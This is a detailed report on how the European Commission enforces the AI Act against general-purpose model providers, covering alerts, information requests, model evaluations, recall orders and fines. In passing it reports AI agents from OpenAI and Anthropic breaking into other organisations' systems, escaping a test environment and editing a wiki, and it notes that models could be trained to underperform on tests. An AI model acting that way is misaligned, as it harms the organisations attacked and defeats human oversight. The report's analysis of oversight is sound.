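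Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The rules separate the panel less strictly from the AI Office. The office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's research centre, and one panel member, Alessandro Abate, is also the office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission pays members for tasks the office requests, so experts who draft an alert on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it.

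No qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026, and the Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November, mentioned none. There could still have been a confidential alert, because the panel's transparency rules do not mention alerts by name and let the secretariat withhold opinions that would reveal business secrets.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely heavily on alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. But applications for the panel stayed open until September 2025, and the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026. The panel therefore existed for only the last two months of the year before enforcement.

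The scientific panel has since had obvious material for an alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their summer break-ins, so an alert about these would have added little except pressure to act. Alerts may matter more for models that the AI Office is not watching, such as a very efficient one that falls below the compute threshold and whose provider has not notified the Commission.

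### Complaints and whistleblowers

Companies that build on a model depend on its provider for documentation, and Article 89(2) gives them a formal right to complain if the provider breaches its duties. The company explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sets out its case, attaches any evidence it has and emails the signed form to the AI Office. Mondaq notes that the complaint does not decide whether the provider is liable, but it can give the office enough facts to open an inquiry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for model tests and fines. Under this regulation, if the Commission opened proceedings because of a complaint, it must let the complainant give its views before closing the case without a fine.

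Companies that build products on general-purpose models will probably complain mostly about missing documentation, because they need it for their own products. They have less reason to investigate a provider's safety testing, and some will hesitate to accuse an important supplier under their own name.

People whom a model harms do not have this right unless they also build on the model. The owner of DseWiki, the wiki that OpenAI's agents edited, could not use this channel just because they own the site, and a novelist could not use it just because she suspects that a company trained a model on her books. Both could write to the AI Office, but the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers either.

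The whistleblower tool could bring in facts that no outsider has. For example, an employee might know when OpenAI's staff first noticed the Hugging Face break-in, which affects whether the company reported it on time. Senders can write in any official EU language through a secure inbox, where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously. A very detailed report from someone on a small team might still reveal who wrote it.

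### A request for information, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information. Like a request for information, an invitation to this dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation.

The request itself must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
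- the information the provider has to supply;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 91 does not fix how long the provider has to reply. The Commission sets the deadline, and the procedural rules require it to consider all the interests involved. The time starts to run on the working day after the request arrives. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline passes and give its reasons. The Commission considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay could harm the investigation.

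The provider or its EU representative supplies the requested information. A lawyer can do this on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible if the information is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The maximum fine for supplying such information is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching the model duties carries the same maximum, so a provider cannot reduce its possible fine by giving a false answer to hide a breach.

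### Whether a provider has to reply

Sources conflict on whether a provider has to answer a request for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In another part of the Act, that phrase refers to a request the recipient can ignore.

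The AI Office itself supervises some AI systems, such as a chat assistant from the company that also made the underlying model. According to Mondaq, the office can send the maker of such a system a simple request for information or adopt a formal decision that demands it. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer.

Article 91, which covers models, provides for only one kind of request and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" in August 2026. A German news agency report, published as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*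 (2026), also describes the Commission's requests to several Chinese companies as binding.

A model provider has to answer the Commission's request for information, whatever the letter's title. The title cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes, though it could make it awkward for the Commission to fine a company that misunderstood the title. The request must state its legal basis, so recipients can check it, and if it is Article 91, they must answer. A company that makes both a model and a system might receive one letter with questions under both sets of rules. It would have to answer the questions about the model but might be free to skip those about the system.

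### The first requests, August 2026

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed them. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, who wrote about the requests that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). 29 August was a Saturday.

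Some of the requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In an October interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. On copyright, the AI Office asked companies how they comply with EU law and told them to provide detailed summaries of their training data.

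The Commission said that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. Mondaq applies this figure to the copyright questions alone, but it almost certainly covers both the copyright and safety questions. Borak applies it to companies asked about safety and security as well as training. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, roughly the same total.

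### How the AI Office chose the recipients

The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report summarised in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In an interview cited in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen similarly said that the Commission had not written to some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months.

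This explains the copyright requests well. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the informal talks. A missing summary comes close to an indicator, a public fact that the office can check in the same way for every company. But the office does not appear to have announced this criterion in advance, and a company without a summary could apparently avoid a formal request by talking to the office.

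The safety strand is harder to explain this way. Virkkunen said that it went to the companies with the most advanced models, most of which were probably already in contact with the Commission. In October she also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received questions, although the Commission had said it was in close contact with both. It is unclear whether either company received a formal request in August, because the Commission had not said by mid-September.

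A small office can reasonably send formal requests to the companies it knows least about and learn about the others through conversation. However, the fines for bad answers in Article 91 apply to replies to a request, so a company that answers vaguely or mistakenly in conversation seems to take less legal risk. Contact with the office is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking to the Commission, and both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. US reactor operators, by contrast, must submit the same set of figures every quarter, however often they talk to the regulator.

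The Commission has not published a list of the recipients, so outsiders cannot check how consistently the office applied its criteria.

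## Model evaluations by the AI Office

A reply to a request for information is still the company's own account of its model. Article 92 lets the AI Office check that account by testing the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the version of 27 July 2026, contains two grounds for an evaluation:

- the office wants to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
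- the office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance, but only if it has first asked for information and what it received is insufficient. The Act does not define "insufficient". A reply with missing documents clearly qualifies, and a complete reply might too. For instance, a provider could report that its model failed every test of bioweapons knowledge, and the office might need to run its own tests to tell whether the testers had tried hard enough to elicit that knowledge.

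The risk ground covers only systemic-risk models, but it requires no earlier request or suspected breach. The words "in particular" mean that the office does not need an alert either. Under this wording, the office could probably test every new systemic-risk model routinely if it had enough staff.

Before evaluating a model on either ground, the office must consult the AI Board. Article 92 does not require it to follow the Board's advice, so the member states on the Board can delay an evaluation but not block it.

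Neither Article 92 nor its implementing rules contain a benchmark, pass mark or testing schedule, so no test score legally triggers an evaluation. If a new model does alarmingly well on a hacking test, the AI Office may evaluate it, write to the provider or do nothing. By contrast, a US nuclear reactor whose scram (rapid shutdown) rate passes 3.0 gets a predetermined inspection in addition to the baseline programme. One argument against a fixed score is that a developer could train its model to underperform on the test. This is a reason to keep some tests secret, but the office could still publish the kinds of result that would normally lead it to evaluate a model.

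Before requesting access to a model, the office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission makes the formal request, which must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The provider or its EU representative must then give access.

### What access the Commission can demand

The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The regulation lists six forms of access. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the regulation.

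| Form of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model thousands of tasks and record its answers |
| Model weights | Run the model on their own computers, or retrain it to see what it can do once it stops refusing |
| Source code | Read the software that runs the model, including its safety filters |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider protects the model against theft |
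| Inspecting and changing the system state | Look at, and alter, the instructions or memory the model is using in the middle of a task |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the provider keeps for its own staff |

The Commission can ask for any level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation does not set this as an upper limit. But the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Testing what thieves could do with a stolen model might justify a demand for the weights, for example, but checking a provider's copyright policy hardly would.

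The decision requesting access can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These conditions matter for testing agents, which use so much computation that a provider's normal usage limits could make an evaluation useless. If testers run 200 hacking tasks ten times each, and each run takes two million tokens, the test would take about two and a half years at 50 tokens a second with one run at a time. With 1,000 runs in parallel, it would take less than a day.

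The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs could train later models to pass them. But logs help a provider notice when a model is doing something it should not. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a server that stores copies of software packages. With logging off, the testers would have to catch such an escape themselves. The regulation has rules for protecting a provider's secrets during an evaluation but none for containing the model.

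It is unsettled whether the Commission can demand access to an unreleased model that a company is still testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report, cites four members of the European Parliament who argue that the current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. On his reading, the AI Office could examine an unreleased model after such a loss of control, but its power to do so beforehand, when testing would be most useful, is much less clear.

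### What changed after the March draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation and took comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of the draft's wording, which differs from the adopted text in several places.

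| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Adopted text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | The last item in the list of forms of access | A separate sentence, which adds that access is not limited to this level |
| Logging | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
| Experts' contracts with providers | The Commission looks at the previous 12 months | The Commission looks at the previous 12 months or longer |
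| Choice of experts | An open and transparent selection procedure, with two exceptions | A call for expressions of interest, which can produce a standing list, with the same two exceptions |

On balance, the Commission kept its powers and gave itself more flexibility. Its main concession to companies is on logging. A provider can now keep its monitoring tools in place and switch them back on after the evaluation.

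AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to employee-level access on the day the Commission published the draft. It argued that the standard was inconsistent because it depended on how each provider organises its staff, and proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The adopted text requires "appropriate" access, a looser test. The objection has some force, because a company that gives few employees access to its weights may seem to owe the Commission less access than a company with lax controls. Specifying that access is not limited to the employees' level deals with this problem, though not in the way the association wanted.

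The association also complained that companies had no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and cited the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The adopted chapter adds no such procedure. A provider can ask for more time and challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision.

Civil society groups want the EU to be able to check companies' evaluation results itself. Article 92 and the regulation largely meet this demand on paper.

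### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. After one public call, it can keep a list of suitable experts and choose from it without a new procedure, which should save time when a model needs urgent testing. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through a procedure under the EU's financial rules.

Experts must be independent of AI providers. When assessing independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and contracts with the provider under test or any other provider. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. Banning experts with recent contracts might leave very few candidates because the field is so small.

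The rules are less specific about experts who have already formed a view of the model. Nothing in the chapter stops a panel member who voted for a qualified alert from testing the model concerned. The direct route is also open, in principle, to Alessandro Abate, a panel member and the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. These people may know the risk best, but a provider could reasonably prefer someone who had not yet taken a position.

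The provider can send the Commission reasoned observations about an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before the appointment. Experts must maintain that security throughout the appointment and are bound by the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy.

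### Staff and test facilities

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This is probably the same team as the safety unit that Tech Policy Press reported had 38 people. The New Indian Express reported in October that the whole office had around 125 staff, so fewer than a third of them work in the unit.

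If six people spent three months on each model, and the unit did nothing else, it could evaluate 24 models a year. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025, and the office also has to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The unit could probably examine a few models thoroughly each year, but not every systemic-risk model. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said the office needed "far more people and technical expertise".

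The Commission plans two new facilities, which are easy to confuse. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, describes both:

- an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027, that will assess systemic risks and how well providers' safeguards work, and must cover cybersecurity;
- a secure testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for their own cyber defence.

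ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's research centre will run the testing platform. Participants will bring their own access to models, pay their own costs and choose their own methods. Under the plan, the platform is not meant for evaluating compliance with the AI Act. In September, the German trade site etailment, relaying a report by Heise, wrote that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. If these environments are the platform, they will not give the AI Office what it needs for evaluations under Article 92.

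The evaluation capacity is more relevant, but the office would not own it, whereas the NRC employs its own inspectors. The plan presents it as a European option for the external evaluations that providers commission under the Code of Practice. Its reports would then reach the AI Office along with the providers' model reports. According to a European Commission press release (2026), the capacity will support the office's regulatory work by strengthening third-party assessment.

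If the new evaluators earn their money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, their contracts will count against them when the Commission later looks for independent experts to test those companies' models. The Commission could avoid this by funding the capacity itself, but the plan sets no budget or headcount for it. The €200 million it mentions for AI and cybersecurity is for research and development of security technology. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* adds that the Commission has not said which models the capacity will assess or which benchmarks it will use.

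### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

EU staff have tested frontier models in 2026 through voluntary arrangements with the companies. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could beat humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access only to vetted organisations, and the EU wanted access too. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos "if needed".

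Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, but they negotiated its scope for months. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying they first had to agree on terms and a framework for secure access. The US government then banned foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

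Newman (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed ENISA's access to the model. The confirmation came about three and a half months after Anthropic's offer. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The agency had also received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and, earlier, to GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the spokesperson said ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

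This access cannot replace an Article 92 evaluation. Anthropic restricts ENISA to defensive uses, such as finding flaws so that their owners can fix them, but an evaluation of systemic risk would have to measure how much the model helps an attacker. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, though it could tell the AI Office what it learned if the terms of access allow this.

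Euronews (2026) described Brussels as reduced to negotiating for access to American models. Under Article 92, the Commission would instead set the deadline and the conditions, and a company that refused would risk a fine. But this power is weaker against a model that a company does not offer in the EU, because the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. A new US export ban could also force a company to choose between breaking American law and refusing the Commission. An anonymous EU official told AFP that a delay like the one over Mythos could happen again.

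### No known evaluation by December 2026

No formal Article 92 evaluation had become public by 4 December 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so it could already have tested another company's model.

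The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic their October requests because it considered their voluntary accounts of the break-ins insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx. That judgement does not justify an evaluation on the compliance ground, which depends on information gathered under Article 91. The replies to the October requests could justify one if they leave important questions unanswered.

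The office could have used the risk ground as soon as its powers began, since both companies had disclosed their break-ins by 30 July. Starting with letters was still sensible, because documents and internal messages are the best evidence of what happened in the summer and when staff noticed. They are much weaker evidence of whether the companies' current models would try to break out again. To test that, the office would have to set hacking tasks for a model in an environment the model could not escape, which neither company had managed to provide.

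## Orders to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall a model

If the AI Office tests a model and finds it dangerous, Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission the power to make the provider fix it. The article is titled "Power to request measures", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request.

### Three kinds of measure

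The European Commission's *Article 93*, in the version of 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Article 53 (the duties of every model provider) and Article 54 (the EU representative);
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level;
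- a restriction on the model's availability on the market, its withdrawal or its recall.

A compliance measure suits simple cases. For example, if a company had not published a summary of its training content, the Commission could tell it to do so by a set date.

The Commission can order mitigation even if the provider has not breached the Act. A provider that has met all its duties could still have to add safeguards if the AI Office's testers find a danger that the provider's own testers missed. For the same reason, the Commission could probably order mitigation for a model released before August 2025, even though its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

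The concern that justifies an order to mitigate must come from an Article 92 evaluation. A company's own incident report is not enough, so the Commission could not order OpenAI or Anthropic to mitigate the risks behind their summer break-ins without first evaluating a model.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the most severe measures, yet the only condition Article 93 sets for them is that they be "necessary and appropriate". Wilson Sonsini and Mondaq both describe them as measures for "serious cases", which is a reasonable prediction of how they will be used, but Article 93 does not contain that condition. The limit on their use comes from the EU law principle of proportionality, under which a measure may not go further than its aim requires. A court would probably annul a recall if a better filter would have solved the problem.

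Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, used similar language on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen, quoting AFP, reports that Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen's headline calls this a threat of recall, which is a little strong for a general answer that named no model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. etailment, relaying Heise, reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. This matters because an order can only affect models on the EU market or about to reach it.

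### The missing Article 55

Compliance measures cover Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets extra duties for systemic-risk models. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, these duties apply "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, so a breach of Article 55 is not automatically a breach of Article 53.

Read literally, this leaves a gap in the enforcement of Article 55. If a company reported a serious incident two months late or protected its model weights badly, the Commission could not order it to comply with Article 55 through a compliance measure. It could order mitigation only after an evaluation, and testing a model does not show whether its provider files reports on time. The Commission could demand the missing information under Article 91, which does mention Article 55, or fine the company under Article 101, which covers any relevant provision of the Act. It could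 also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although on this reading it could not simply order the provider to correct the breach.

The gap may be deliberate. The contents list at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows Articles 53 and 54 in one section of Chapter V and Article 55 in the next, so the drafters may have meant compliance measures for the ordinary duties and mitigation measures for systemic-risk models. That division suits the duty to assess and mitigate risks, but it suits incident reporting and cybersecurity much less well. The gap seems at least as likely to be an oversight, though the EU amended the Act in July 2026 without correcting it.

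Commentators' summaries of the power are broader than the text. Mondaq refers to "corrective measures" and Wilson Sonsini to "corrective or risk-mitigation measures", without tying them to particular articles. The Commission could probably work around the gap by restricting a model until the provider had met its Article 55 duties, if the breach was serious enough to justify that. It could also use the prospect of a fine to persuade the provider to act.

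### What restriction, withdrawal and recall mean

The Act does not define restriction. Its definitions of withdrawal and recall, in the European Commission's edition of Article 3, refer to AI systems rather than models. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable its use.

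Applying these definitions to models takes some adaptation. The examples below are not in the Act.

| Measure | Model that customers reach through an interface | Model whose weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Offer it only to vetted customers, or switch off a function such as browsing the internet | Stop offering the most capable version for download |
| Withdrawal | Stop selling access in the EU, directly or through cloud companies | Remove the download and ask hosting platforms to do the same |
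| Recall | Cut off existing customers, including products built on the model | Warn users and ask them to delete or replace their copies |

When a model runs only on the provider's servers, withdrawal and recall are almost the same, because the provider supplies the service anew with every query. The provider can cut off access for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June. Companies that had built products on the model would bear most of the cost. Cornelißen advises them to write their software so that they can change models with a configuration setting, and to test a fallback in advance.

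Public weights are much harder to deal with because the provider cannot control copies on other people's computers. The definition of recall helps a little, since it depends on a measure's aim and not its success. A provider that did everything it could to get copies deleted might therefore comply even if thousands of copies stayed in use and the danger remained.

Article 93 orders can also be sent only to providers. If someone retrained an open model enough to count as the provider of the result, the Commission could send that person an order too. For smaller modifications, it could send one only to the original developer, who may have no influence over the modified version. National authorities, or the AI Office where it supervises the system, could still act against products built on the model.

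The Commission would therefore have to act before release for open models, although it may not receive a signatory's full model report until release day or later.

### Commitments that end the matter

Under Article 93, the AI Office may, but need not, open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any of these measures. Cornelißen writes that such a dialogue normally comes first, which may turn out to be true.

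Under Article 93(3), if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, for example, a company might commit to running all hacking tests on machines with no internet connection and letting an outside auditor check this every quarter. The Commission would get specific, enforceable safeguards without a long dispute over whether the company had broken the law.

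A provider cannot offer commitments under Article 93(3) if its model is outside the systemic-risk class, and neither can a systemic-risk provider whose only breach is failing to publish a training summary. The article also does not require the Commission to publish the commitments or to ask outsiders whether they are strong enough, which is a weakness when the company knows far more about its model than the office does. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked for a formal way for civil society groups and independent researchers to submit evidence, but the adopted text does not provide one.

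Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks binding commitments, if the closing decision relied on false or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 of the Act does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the breach amounted to an infringement of the Act or a failure to comply with a requested measure.

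### Interim measures

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a faster tool that Article 93 does not mention. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it finds at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. It does not need an evaluation to do this, as it does for mitigation measures, which can be ordered without a breach.

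CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the Commission to delete this power from the draft. It argued that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements, and that such measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. Uuk supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. He also wanted the Commission to be able to use it after opening proceedings, but the adopted text still allows it only before then.

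CCIA Europe has a point about the legal basis. The regulation relies on two clauses of the Act that let the Commission lay down arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings, and an order keeping a product off the market is not obviously an arrangement for either. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so an interim order only does so sooner. If so, it would usually be safer to use Article 93 directly, because it does not require an apparent breach and Article 101 expressly provides for fines when a provider fails to comply with an Article 93 measure.

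Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures cover models already on sale. The adopted text does not say so, but the Act defines "making available" as any commercial supply on the EU market, not just the first. Preventing a model from being made available should therefore include stopping further sales.

### Hearings and courts

Article 94 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must give the company at least ten working days to be heard before taking the measure, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the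 measure.

CCIA Europe complained that the draft clause on interim measures contained no right to be heard. The adopted clause has none either, but Article 94 gives providers that right, so this objection is weaker than the one about the legal basis.

The implementing regulation gives providers stronger rights in proceedings for a fine, including access to the Commission's file after the Commission has sent them its preliminary findings. It has no matching rule for Article 93 orders, although a recall could cost a company far more than a fine. The provider could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. Article 94 gives no right to a hearing to companies that have built products on the model, even though a recall might harm them more than it harms the provider.

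A provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an order. It might first have to show that the court can review a "request", but this should not be difficult, because ignoring the request can lead to a fine. The court would check whether the order was lawful, and could annul it but not write a different one. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union more power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. A lawsuit does not suspend an order, so a provider facing a recall would also have to ask the court to suspend the order temporarily.

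### From informal contact to recall

Commentators often describe these powers as steps of increasing severity. This table lists them in that order, along with the informal talks that usually come first.

| Step | Legal basis | Precondition | Safeguards for the provider | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal talks | None needed | None | Participation is voluntary | Regular since August 2025 |
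| Structured dialogue | Articles 91(2), 92(7) and 93(2) | None | No procedure laid down | Unclear |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Information necessary to assess compliance | Must state purpose, deadline and possible fines | More than 30 companies in August 2026; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Board consulted; provider can comment on experts | None known |
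| Compliance measure | Article 93(1)(a) | Necessary and appropriate | Hearing | None known |
| Mitigation measure | Article 93(1)(b) | Evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Hearing | None known |
| Binding commitments | Article 93(3) | Offer during a structured dialogue | Provider chooses what to offer | None known |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate | Hearing | None known |

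"None known" does not mean that a power is unused, because the Commission may have acted without announcing it.

The Commission can start proceedings for a fine whenever it suspects a punishable breach, so fines are not a step in this sequence. Interim measures are also separate, since they are available only before such proceedings open.

### Which steps can the Commission skip?

Only three of the steps legally depend on an earlier one:

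- an evaluation to check compliance needs a request for information that produced too little;
- a mitigation measure needs an evaluation;
- binding commitments need a structured dialogue.

The Commission can skip earlier steps. If it is investigating a risk, it can evaluate a systemic-risk model without first asking for information. It can order a provider to comply with Article 53 without a dialogue or an evaluation. It can also go straight to a recall if it can show that this is necessary and appropriate. If it wrote to a provider on Monday 5 October and allowed the minimum ten working days for a hearing, it could order a recall on 20 October, or sooner in an emergency.

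The European Commission's policy is to start with technical compliance dialogues, which its help page answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice". The answer says the AI Office "may" use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. The Commission could depart from this policy without breaking the Act. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* gives an example from May 2026, before the formal powers applied. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had offered access to its own new model unprompted.

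The Commission has a good legal reason to start with milder steps. To defend a recall in court, it would need evidence that the model was dangerous and that nothing milder would work, and it would normally get that evidence through requests for information and evaluations. But in an emergency where the danger is already obvious, the freedom to skip those steps is valuable.

The Act does not limit how long a step can last, and the Commission has no deadline for assessing a provider's answers. On 11 October it was still reviewing the replies to its August requests, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. Uuk noted that the draft regulation left the length of an evaluation to the Commission, and the adopted text does the same. The regulation's five-year limit applies only to fines, so the Commission could in principle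 order a measure years after the conduct that prompted it.

This flexibility helps when the office has to learn about a new kind of model as it goes. But a company in talks with the office cannot tell when the talks will count as having failed, and a model may be obsolete before the office finishes dealing with it. Article 93 also does not specify how a restriction ends. A US reactor in Column 2 of the Action Matrix can leave it by passing a known inspection, while a provider whose model the Commission had restricted would have to negotiate an end to the restriction or hope that the order itself set the conditions.

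## Fines and the procedure that leads to them

An Article 93 order tells a provider what to change, while a fine punishes it for something it has already done. Article 101, in the European Commission's edition of 27 July 2026, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the "relevant provisions" of the Act;
- ignored a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
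- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The first ground for a fine is failing to meet a duty, such as assessing systemic risks or reporting a serious incident. Under the other three, a provider can be fined for obstructing the Commission, even if its model turns out to be safe.

The Act does not define intent or negligence. The nearest guidance comes from *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 case about privacy fines. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. If the court reads Article 101 the same way, a provider will not avoid a fine by saying that it misunderstood the Act.

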